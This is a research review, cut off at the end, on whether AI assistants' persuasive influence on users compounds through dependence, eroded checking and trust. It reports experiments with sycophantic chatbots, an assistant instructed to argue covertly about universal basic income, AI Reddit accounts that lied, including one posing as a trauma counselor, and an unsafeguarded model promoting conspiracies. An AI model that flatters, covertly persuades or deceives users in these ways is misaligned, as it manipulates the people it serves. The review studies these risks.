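Habitually asking the assistant before asking other people could make someone easier to persuade, even if she felt no warmth toward it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested whether constant affirmation encourages that habit. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks, mostly about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

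Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to their chatbot, and how inclined to take it to friends and family. They still favored friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted, which looks more like a one-time shift than a self-reinforcing loop, though three weeks is a short time in which to see a loop develop.

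The reason for the shift helps to separate the dependence view from the view that belief and trust raise each other. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their opinions than users of the neutral one. If agreement worked mainly by confirming people's opinions, we might expect them to be more certain and to prefer the chatbot for that reason. Ibrahim and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the shift passed through various intermediate feelings. Feeling understood by the chatbot accounted for 59% of it, finding the conversations helpful for 48% and feeling better afterward for 34%, while certainty didn't account for it.

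These percentages add up to more than 100 because the feelings overlap. The researchers measured these feelings but didn't vary them independently, so people who liked the chatbot for some other reason may have said that it understood them. It's also unclear whether feeling understood grows with use. It rose slightly over three weeks with the sycophantic and neutral chatbots, but a combined measure of feeling understood and connected fell by 1.7 points a week in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The two teams used different models and topics, either of which might explain the conflict.

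People spent as much time with others as before, which counts against the simple explanation that hours with the assistant replace hours with friends. But those who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with that time than those who used the neutral one, by 0.20 SD, apparently because the people in their lives no longer seemed much more understanding than the chatbot.

However, the woman could have dinner with her sister every Sunday and never bring up the congestion charge. In another of the experiments, 592 people discussed a problem once with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, then imagined discussing it with someone they normally confide in. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD) than those who used the neutral one, and they expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (0.18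 SD). If they acted on those feelings, their friends would lose influence over them on one topic after another, even if they saw each other as often as before. The experiment was too short to show whether they did.

People tend to pick the system that affirms them. A separate group of 500 had short conversations with unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it said it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say its advice was the most useful, and those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice.

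People came to depend on the sycophantic chatbot because it agreed with them, and they might depend on it less if it began to argue. In the three-week study, participants felt less understood by the challenging version, found it less helpful and were less willing to act on its advice. A sycophantic assistant could still steer people on questions where they have no settled opinion, or by choosing which of their inclinations to encourage, but it would have much less freedom to talk them out of their beliefs.

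Affirmation may not be necessary. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, one version of the chatbot had no information about its users, one received summaries of their earlier conversations, and one received their answers to a long questionnaire. People came to feel closer to all three at the same rate. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that giving their chatbot a memory made little difference to most outcomes. Repeated use seems to matter more than how much information the system has about the user.

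By the end of the five days, participants were more comfortable asking an AI chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an expert or an acquaintance. Their willingness to take the chatbot's advice rose slightly, by roughly 0.08 SD per session. At first the two personalized versions did worse on this measure than the non-personalized version. The researchers suggest that unexpected familiarity may have felt intrusive. The gap had narrowed considerably by the last session. This is modest support for the idea that repetition reduces resistance, but being willing to take relationship advice one has asked for is very different from yielding to an argument one disagrees with.

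### Checking and reasoning

Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when someone uses a calculator for the arithmetic in a problem and works out the rest herself. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish this from cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI system's answer as her own with little scrutiny. The difference matters for persuasion because someone who has an assistant add up traffic counts can still question the conclusion, but if it does the reasoning too, she may have no reasoning of her own to check the conclusion against.

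Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents. Two-thirds of the participants could choose to consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, on others.

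People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident overall (77% versus 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Participants who consulted the chatbot on a puzzle it got wrong adopted its answer about 80% of the time. This overstates how much they deferred to it, because many of them would have given the same wrong answer anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. Accuracy fell by 14.3 points across all the puzzles the chatbot got wrong, but people consulted it on only 53% of those. If the other puzzles were unaffected, the bad advice led to about 27 fewer correct answers per 100 consultations, which is still a large effect given that people were free to ignore the chatbot.

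In a further experiment with 450 people, the researchers paid some participants for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% in the control group. It seems that many people could have caught the errors but hadn't made the effort. The researchers introduced the payments and the feedback together, so the effect of each is unknown.

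Each of these experiments took place in one sitting, so they don't show whether surrendering once makes a person more likely to do it again. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this in three randomized experiments. Participants worked through a series of problems either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and those with GPT-5 often just asked it for the answer. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems, which participants could skip without penalty.

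| Task | People analyzed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed weak solvers from the control group but kept weak solvers in the chatbot group who had copied its answers. When the researchers instead screened people with a short test beforehand, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The control group had also just spent ten minutes practicing, so part of the gap may come from that practice rather than from any harm to the chatbot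 group.

How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group. Since people chose how to use it, those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start, although the two groups had scored about the same on the earlier test.

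Liu and colleagues propose a loop to explain the loss of persistence. When a chatbot finishes tasks in seconds, people come to expect tasks to take seconds, so working alone feels harder and they hand over the next task more readily. If this applies to checking, each time the woman let the assistant look up a traffic figure, she would find it a little more tiresome to look one up herself. The experiments are consistent with the first pass through this loop, but they lasted only ten to fifteen minutes and people were tested immediately afterward, so the effect could have faded by the next morning.

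Some evidence suggests that AI differs from older tools in this respect. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students retained less mathematical knowledge when they used generative AI, a decline that calculators and search engines hadn't caused. Its explanation is that the older tools left the reasoning to the student.

The month-long study of news judgments by Rani and colleagues comes closest to linking persuasion with weaker checking. Participants' unaided accuracy fell, mostly on fake items, and people who have become worse at spotting fakes should be easier to fool. But the researchers never had the chatbot argue for something false at the end of the month, so the study doesn't show whether participants had become easier to persuade.

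### Handing over judgment in real conversations

Experiments can show that people will defer to a chatbot, but not how often they do so on important matters in their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which a user handed over moral judgments or important personal decisions. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

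Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on society and culture, but less than 1% of those on software. In some conversations, users returned dozens of times to ask what to text a romantic partner, and apparently sent the replies word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

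Such cases were more frequent when users showed signs of attachment or reliance, or treated the assistant as an authority. The dependence view predicts this association, though causation may run the other way, or a crisis in the user's life may cause both. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. If companies train models on such approval, they may encourage the behavior.

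Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated episodes compound through changes in the user's circumstances rather than in her mind. When a person acts on a distorted belief, her new circumstances reflect the distortion. For instance, a woman who breaks with a friend on an assistant's advice has one fewer person to tell her that the assistant is wrong. The argument is plausible, but for privacy reasons the researchers could study only single conversations, so they couldn't follow anyone from one episode to the next. They found that distorted beliefs often escalated within a conversation, but the users in those cases mostly sought out the distortion and built on it themselves, which makes it hard to call them persuaded.

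### From dependence to persuasion

The evidence that people become dependent on AI is much stronger than the evidence that dependence makes them easier to persuade. Most studies have ended with questions about feelings, preferences or skill, rather than a test of whether participants had become easier to persuade.

Akbulut and colleagues included something like a behavioral test. After the last session, participants listed unusual uses for a household object, believing that part of their bonus depended on the uses being plausible. The chatbot offered suggestions, some of them impossible. The three groups accepted about the same number of impossible suggestions. In a secondary analysis, people whose chatbot remembered them accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, by 0.17 SD. Again, the study had no comparison group without a chatbot.

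Dependence also might not make people easier to persuade. Many people depend on a navigation app to get around a city, but they wouldn't let it influence their views on immigration. Similarly, someone may rely on an assistant only for tasks where its help is obviously good, and stay wary of its arguments.

Dependence can increase influence even if susceptibility never changes, because it brings more conversations. If each argument moves a person by 1 unit and half of any opinion shift fades within a month, someone who hears one argument a month levels off at a shift of 2 units, and someone who hears one every day levels off at about 44. Real people would reach the end of the scale long before that, but more frequent arguments would still produce a larger shift.

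### When relying on an adviser makes sense

People often have good reason not to check an assistant's answers, though the studies on checking seem to assume that they should. Suppose a user began with no idea how good the assistant was, and it has since answered forty questions of one kind correctly. By a standard estimate, the chance of an error on the next one is 1 in 42, or about 2.4%. If checking takes ten minutes and an error would lose her three hours, checking saves time on average only when the chance of error is above 5.6%, so she is right to stop checking.

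Surrendering to a faulty chatbot still helped participants overall. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, far more often than a real assistant would be on such puzzles. Yet people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, averaged over its right and wrong answers, compared with 46% for people working alone. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Sharma and colleagues similarly note that people who navigate by GPS and can no longer steer by the stars haven't lost any control over their lives.

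The same reasoning applies when the assistant replaces friends as advisers. If the woman used to ask three friends a yes-or-no question, and each was right 70% of the time independently of the others, the majority was right 78% of the time. An assistant that is right 85% of the time is a better adviser than all three together. But when it is wrong, at least two of the three friends would have contradicted it 78% of the time, and if she no longer asks them, she won't find out.

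The forty correct answers she received are also weak evidence that the assistant is right about the congestion charge if they concerned recipes and train times. And they came from an assistant that was trying to help her. If the company later changed it to favor certain policies, her experience would still lead her to trust it, and she would already have stopped making the checks that might have alerted her.

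## The case that influence limits itself

Suppose the company does change the woman's assistant to favor certain policies. In July she asks it about a bus route, and it ends its answer by saying that the congestion charge will speed up the buses. A week later she asks about her gas bill, and it brings up the charge again. She begins to feel nagged, and the next time it mentions the charge she replies that her sister has to drive to work. By September she takes any question about money to a rival company's assistant. The first assistant has argued for the charge far more often than it did in March, but it has less influence over her than it had then.

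She became harder to persuade and gave the assistant fewer chances. In the simple model, growing resistance means that the amplification rate, g, is negative. With g at −0.1 instead of 0.1, the accumulated shift levels off at 3.3 units instead of 10, and by then each attempt moves her a third less than the first did. Having fewer chances also keeps the shift small, but it would do so even if each success made her easier to persuade. So only evidence about resistance can contradict the claim that persuasion compounds, and most of the evidence that influence limits itself is about chances.

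### How people resist

Friestad and Wright (1994) complained in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that theories of persuasion had long ignored what ordinary people know about it. Over a lifetime, people learn what salespeople want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. In the model, consumers use a sales attempt to judge the marketer as well as the product. A shopper who hears that an offer ends tonight may recognize the tactic and learn more about the salesman than about the offer. If the same holds for AI systems, an assistant risks revealing its goal each time it argues for something, which would weaken its next attempt.

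This knowledge helps only if it comes to mind. The textbook chapter *Persuasion and attitude change* summarizes Campbell and Kirmani's (2000) argument that people infer a persuader's motives more readily when they have mental capacity to spare and the motives are easy to think of. Someone who asks an AI assistant for help halfway through a tax form is busy with the form and, unlike a shopper on a car lot, doesn't expect a sales pitch.

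Reactance is a different kind of resistance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in the 1960s. When people feel that someone is taking away their freedom to choose or think as they like, they want it back and may assert it by doing or believing the opposite. They can react this way without doubting the facts. The woman might accept every traffic figure the assistant gives her and still refuse to change her mind because it keeps telling her what to think. But reactance is a response to pressure, so a gentle assistant may provoke very little.

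Around the same time William McGuire, also a psychologist, compared resistance to persuasion with immunity to disease. He studied beliefs that almost everyone shares and nobody attacks, such as the belief that brushing your teeth is good for you. When someone attacked these beliefs, people gave them up surprisingly easily because they had never needed to defend them. People held out better against a strong attack if they had first read a weaker one together with its refutation, an effect McGuire called inoculation.

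Inoculation would make a person harder to persuade in June if she had seen what was wrong with a poor argument in March. Its effect is less clear if the March argument convinced her, which is the case that matters for compounding, because she never practiced answering it. Resistance could therefore grow among users an assistant fails to persuade while susceptibility grows among those it persuades, much as belief-based trust updating predicts for skeptics and undecided people.

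### Vigilance

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has a more general reason to doubt that people are easy to lead. If our ancestors had believed whatever others told them, liars would have exploited them until listening did more harm than good, and communication would have collapsed. Mercier concludes that people evolved to be vigilant, comparing claims with what they already know, weighing the reasons behind them, and keeping track of who deserves their trust.

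Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, draw on Mercier to argue that mass persuasion mostly fails unless it fits what people already want or value. They cite a review of 40 field experiments on American general elections, in which the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate was zero. Commercial advertising does a little better. A 1% increase in spending typically raises sales by about 0.1%. People tend to adjust their views toward new information, but the adjustment is usually small and rarely lasts.

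A vigilant person should still be persuaded by good reasons, and a chatbot can produce them faster than any canvasser. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, finds it reassuring that the amount of information in a chatbot's messages predicted how persuasive they were, and that the tricks psychologists have cataloged mattered less. But Simon points out in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that some of the most persuasive models in the same research were among the least accurate. In a ten-minute conversation, people can mostly judge only whether a claim sounds plausible, not whether it is true.

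Vigilance should stop influence from building up when people discover that a source misled them, but on policy questions they rarely find out.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from a field experiment by Velez and colleagues, who built an assistant and let people use it for whatever they liked. In the summer of 2026 they emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The assistant ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option, and had web search, voice and most of the other features of a commercial product. People who already used another assistant could import a file of their preferences.

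For four weeks, everyone used the unmodified assistant and received small payments for tasks such as planning a trip or fact-checking a political claim. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks.

| Group | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Argued against the user's view of universal basic income when an opening arose | Impressions of autumn |
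| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Impressions of autumn |
| Overt | 632 | Unmodified | Openly argued against the user's view of universal basic income |

They chose universal basic income (UBI) to give persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it connects naturally to jobs, bills and automation. They told the assistant to add a sentence or two on UBI at most once in a conversation, and only where the remark fit.

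The assistant had fewer chances to bring up UBI with the covert group than the researchers expected. They had thought nearly everyone in the group would encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all three groups an economics story in their daily news digest and a set of suggested topics about money and the economy. Even so, 40% of the covert group never encountered UBI. The assistant mentioned it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations and argued its assigned side only 1.2 times per person on average.

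By the end, the covert group had moved 0.034 SD toward the assistant's side, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single overt conversation moved people 0.36 SD. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect ran from roughly zero to 0.069 SD. On the yes-or-no version of the question, covert persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance.

The rarity of covert arguments explains only part of this gap. If the whole effect came from people who had heard the assistant argue its side at least once, the effect on those people was about 0.068 SD, less than a fifth of the overt effect. The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words naming and discussing UBI, compared with 212 in the overt chat. If persuasion were proportional to length and never faded, 1.2 short arguments would have moved the average person by about 0.11 SD, three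 times the observed effect. Either a passing remark is less persuasive per word than a sustained argument, or most of its effect had worn off by the survey.

Some evidence suggests that the effect wears off. It was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up UBI in the day before the survey, but 0.059 SD when the researchers widened the window to a week. They ran this analysis after seeing the main results, and people who discuss the economy the day before a survey may be unusual in other ways.

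People who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded. The researchers replayed each person's chats from the first four weeks through the covert version of the assistant to predict how often UBI would come up. The third of people with the highest predictions went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest, but the effect was no larger in the group that had more.

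This is at most weak evidence against compounding. Influence that builds on itself should rise faster than the number of arguments, but the overall effect was too small for the experiment to detect even an additive pattern. If every argument had counted equally, the most exposed third would have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the least exposed third, well within the margin of error.

### Why the weekly surveys stayed flat

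Participants answered one question about UBI each week. Across seven surveys, the estimated effect ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, with no sign that it grew over the eight weeks of influence.

The simple model suggests another reason for the flat line, since compounding matters little when each shift has mostly faded before the next attempt. Suppose that only a share q of conversations contains a persuasion attempt. The average shift then levels off at

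qs / (d − qg),

provided that d is larger than qg. With s = 1 and d = 0.2, as before, the long-run shift is as follows.

| Share of conversations with an attempt | g = −0.1 | g = 0 | g = 0.1 | g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.3 | 5.0 | 10.0 | accelerates |
| Half | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| One in ten | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

If 3.4% of conversations were persuasive, the share Velez and colleagues recorded, the shift would level off at 0.17 without compounding and at 0.18 with an amplification rate of 0.3. The same rate would cause runaway growth if every conversation were persuasive. The numbers other than the 3.4% are invented, but no weekly survey of this size could detect a difference this small.

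This supports the self-limiting view as long as persuasive conversations stay as rare as they were in the experiment, because compounding would then hardly matter even if it exists. If people started to discuss politics with their assistants every day, the flat line from 2026 would be a poor guide to what happened next.

### What users noticed

Compared with the control group, the covert group agreed more that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (0.12 SD). They were also less willing to keep using it or to recommend it to a friend (0.11 SD each). These differences are about an eighth of a point on five-point scales. In SDs, however, they are three or four times as large as the change in opinion about UBI, so the covert assistant apparently raised people's suspicions more than it changed their views.

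Over the eight weeks, they sent an average of 4 fewer messages than the other groups, which was not a statistically significant difference. However, participants earned $4 for each week in which they had ten conversations, which gave anyone tempted to leave a reason to stay. The covert group also didn't trust the platform any less. This fits poorly with the persuasion knowledge model, in which people use a persuasion attempt to revise their opinion of the persuader.

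The overt conversation is a bigger difficulty. Participants rated it 1.55 SD more likely to be an attempt to persuade them, and 1.28 SD more biased, than the control group's chat about autumn. They saw what the chatbot was doing, and it still moved them ten times as far as the covert version had. Noticing an attempt to persuade therefore isn't enough to stop a good argument from working, although participants might have moved even further if they hadn't noticed.

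When people notice that an AI is trying to influence them, this may shorten the conversation more than it weakens the influence. The people in the overt conversation were being paid to complete a survey, but at home they could have closed the window. The researchers tested this indirectly by generating new replies, under the overt instruction, to the opening messages of covert conversations. They then scored both sets of replies with a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on average. A company that wanted more influence per conversation might therefore lose users.

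### What the experiment did not test

At the end of the eight weeks, the covert group chatted about autumn, and only people who had used the unmodified assistant had the overt conversation about UBI. The study therefore didn't measure whether two months of covert argument had made people easier or harder to persuade openly. To measure that, some of the covert group would have needed to have the overt conversation too.

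One comparison offers weak evidence against the dependence view. Before the study began, the researchers tested an overt conversation about UBI on a separate online sample, which moved people by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. In the final survey, people who had used the researchers' assistant for about three months moved by only 0.36 SD. If long use made people much easier to persuade in general, they should have moved more than the online sample. But voters who answer an email differ from people who regularly take online surveys, and the chatbot in the final survey wasn't the assistant the voters were used to.

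The researchers list limitations that could make covert persuasion look either stronger or weaker than it would be in ordinary life. Opinions on UBI were easy to change, and the researchers paid people to chat and nudged them toward economic topics, so covert persuasion might work less well outside the study, especially on a polarized issue. On the other hand, they kept the assistant restrained and gave it only an instruction, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive or feed it slanted sources. Participants had also used the assistant for only four weeks when the arguing began, and they had agreed at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have put them on guard.

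### Where is the persuasion?

If AI systems could sway people in daily life as they do in experiments, the effects ought to be visible by now. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for them and found very little. Campaigns in the 2026 American midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost heavily. Polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas a late swing toward the party that spent more on AI ads would have led polls to underestimate Republicans.

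Some campaigns also used chatbots to text voters, which is closer to what the experiments study. In one of them, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those continued the conversation for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand people targeted. Foreign propaganda also had little reach. OpenAI's first report on groups that used its models for covert influence described five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread beyond their own accounts. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

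Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion easy, because participants volunteer their attention, treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source and probably don't hold their views very strongly. Simon also thinks that getting people's attention is harder than making a persuasive argument. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, campaigns spend $48 to $75 to persuade one voter with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Since a chatbot's arguments cost almost nothing, a saving of about half or less suggests that most of the money is spent on getting people to listen.

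The election results are weak evidence, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. Ads also differ from conversations, even when AI makes them. The first OpenAI report dates from 2024, when models were far less capable. The response rate to the text messages is more convincing, because it directly measures how few people will talk to a campaign's chatbot.

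Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to the lack of effects seen in the real world than to the experiments, but describes one exception. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users by how often people reported changing their view. The AI also lied freely, in one case posing as a trauma counselor. People come to that forum to hear arguments, so the AI did not have to win their attention first.

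This problem is partly solved for assistants too. A campaign has to interrupt a stranger, but the woman opens her assistant every day unprompted. After that, politics only has to come up, and Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic that suggest how often it does. In one week of September 2026, 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues more broadly.

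Even these small shares add up, because people have a lot of conversations. Participants in the field experiment averaged about eight a week, so 5.75% is roughly one conversation on politics or society every two weeks, or 24 a year. These conversations won't be spread evenly across real users, and those who raise politics most often are probably the most engaged, with the firmest opinions. Still, for many people, influence would be limited by how quickly each conversation's effect fades rather than by a complete lack of such conversations.

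### Arguing with a machine

The resistance that psychologists describe depends on people arguing back, at least silently. People seem less inclined to do this with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others to a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view.

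People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed, programmed ones. Tomaino proposes that people defend a position partly because they hope to change the other person's mind, and they see little point in trying that with a machine.

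This weakens the comparison with human salespeople, on which the self-limiting view partly relies. People may recognize an AI's motives and still not bother to dispute what it tells them. McGuire's work suggests that this could also matter later, if people who don't answer one argument get no practice in answering the next.

However, the effect might fade with long use. Sycophantic assistants give in quickly when someone objects, and a person who has seen hers back down repeatedly may stop thinking it is impossible to persuade. She might then argue with it more, or she might enjoy winning and trust it more. Tomaino's participants also had little stake in when people exercise. The woman's sister drives to work, so she has a reason to object even if she can't persuade the assistant.

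### Raising resistance with a warning

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested whether a short warning could make people more resistant. Just before a persuasive conversation, some participants read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade, and may present one side selectively. The other participants read no warning.

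In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In another, 1,216 discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against the participant's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle. Across both experiments combined, warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, some participants were also told which side the chatbot would take, but this made no detectable difference.

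The figure of one half is less certain than its interval suggests. It averages percentage reductions across topics, and the chatbot's success varied a great deal between topics. Measured in points on a 100-point scale, the average reduction was 2.1, about a quarter of the typical 8.4-point shift without a warning. The studies also had no control group that discussed a neutral topic, so part of the 8.4-point shift may be people with strong initial answers drifting back toward the middle. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion. Some warned participants may also have been persuaded but reluctant to admit that a chatbot had swayed them.

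Even so, a warning of a few sentences clearly made a difference, and it did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI in general (a drop of 0.8 points out of 100). If this holds up, people can become less susceptible without losing overall trust. That matters for the view that belief and trust raise each other, since on that view trust is the main thing that makes a person persuadable. Such a warning might also protect people from manipulation without putting them off a useful tool, but Orchinik and Rand have not yet tested whether it makes people resist accurate and helpful arguments just as much.

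The result also counts against the idea that people are already vigilant, because a reminder that chatbots can be slanted would have added little if participants had been on their guard. It seems more likely that they knew this but weren't thinking about it, as Campbell and Kirmani's account would predict. General familiarity with AI may not help much. In a small pilot course, *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026), 14 participants improved on measures of understanding, applying and detecting AI, but their scores for handling AI persuasion rose only from 25.4 to 25.9.

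Orchinik and Rand measured attitudes immediately after a single conversation, which came right after the warning. People who see a notice every morning for a year may start to ignore it, as they do cookie banners. A warning might also need an occasional booster, like McGuire's inoculations. To find out, researchers would have to warn people once and then try to persuade them again weeks later.

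## Whether persuasion raises or erodes trust

If the assistant persuades the woman to support the congestion charge in March, she might trust it more because it explained the traffic figures, or less because it pushed her. The loop between belief and trust works only if she trusts it more. But the assistant can also gain influence if she comes to trust her newspaper and her sister less, even if she trusts it no more than before.

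### Trust after a successful argument

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. The first of their four experiments used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. People also rated their trust in AI in general from 1 to 7, before and after the conversation. Trust rose by 0.52 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and by 0.37 points when it argued against it.

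If the gap between those two increases is real, misleading people raises trust slightly more than correcting them does. But the gap is only 0.09 SD, and the researchers hadn't planned the comparison. In the second experiment, which used the standard GPT-4o, a gap of the same size could have been due to chance. Costello and colleagues also report a pooled result in which people led away from the theory trusted AI more, which contradicts their abstract and may be a labeling error.

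The increase in trust in both groups is more directly relevant to compounding. Belief-based trust updating predicts that undecided people will come to trust a persuasive source more, whichever side it takes. The result fits that prediction, but it would fit equally well if people had simply enjoyed a well-informed conversation. The experiments can't separate these explanations because nobody talked to the AI about a neutral topic. The researchers left out a neutral-conversation group because an unrelated chat doesn't change belief in conspiracy theories. Such a chat may well change trust, though, as ordinary use seemed to do in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues.

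Afterward, everyone whom the chatbot had led toward a theory read a notice that it had probably told them falsehoods, then talked to another AI, which rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. People accepted a correction from an AI minutes after learning that an AI had deceived them, which suggests that learning this hadn't destroyed their trust. However, the researchers measured only belief at that point, and the notice may have caused part of the drop.

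### Flattery or a changed mind

Participants in those experiments started out undecided, but a chatbot can flatter people who already have an opinion. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how flattery affects trust. In one, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives. The chatbot was instructed to treat their actions either as reasonable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

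People who talked to the sycophantic version were 25% more convinced they had been in the right. They rated its responses 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They also trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more.

Belief and trust rose together in this experiment, as the loop predicts, but flattery could have raised both without either affecting the other. It also had no neutral chatbot, so part of the gap in trust may have arisen because the critical version lost trust by condemning people. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral version hard to build. Ibrahim and colleagues did include one, which laid out several perspectives without taking sides, and people were still more inclined to take their problems to the sycophantic chatbot. Affirmation itself therefore seems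 to affect at least which source people prefer.

Disagreement may affect trust more than extra flattery does. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 Americans discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement scored 0.52 points lower on trust than the default model, on a five-point scale. The two versions told to be sycophantic scored no higher than the default. The default already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time, so extra flattery may have had little to add. In separate tests, the more extreme sycophantic version gave the right answer only 9% of the time after repeated pushback, compared with 82% for the accuracy-first version.

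People trusted the accuracy-first version less than the others, but there was no detectable difference in how often the versions changed people's opinions, which happened in about 37% of discussions. This suggests that changing someone's mind isn't enough to earn trust. The versions also differed in how they changed opinions. People's opinions became stronger in 28% of discussions with the default model and 19% with the accuracy-first one, while people became less confident in 4% and 14%, respectively. So people may have trusted the assistant for strengthening opinions they already held, but the study had too few people, about 50 per version, to settle this.

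Rathje, Ye and colleagues come closer to separating flattery from persuasion in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which covers 3,285 people and four political topics. Sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme mainly by presenting one-sided facts, but people enjoyed them mainly for their validation. Chatbots that challenged people made their attitudes less extreme, yet people considered them highly biased. An argument can evidently change someone's attitude while lowering their opinion of whoever made it. Perceived bias and enjoyment aren't the same as trust, but these results fit poorly with the idea that people feel goodwill toward whoever changes their mind.

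Tone may explain some of the trust an AI loses when it disagrees with people. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that was either warm and personal or neutral and machine-like. When the tone was machine-like, people trusted the AI's integrity 0.61 points more, on a scale from 0 to 7, if it told them they were right than if it told them they were wrong. The warm tone reduced that gap by 0.57 points, nearly all of it, though the estimate is very imprecise. Tone made no clear difference to trust in the AI's competence. Still, a warm assistant might be able to argue people out of their opinions without losing much of their trust.

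### When misleading advice costs trust
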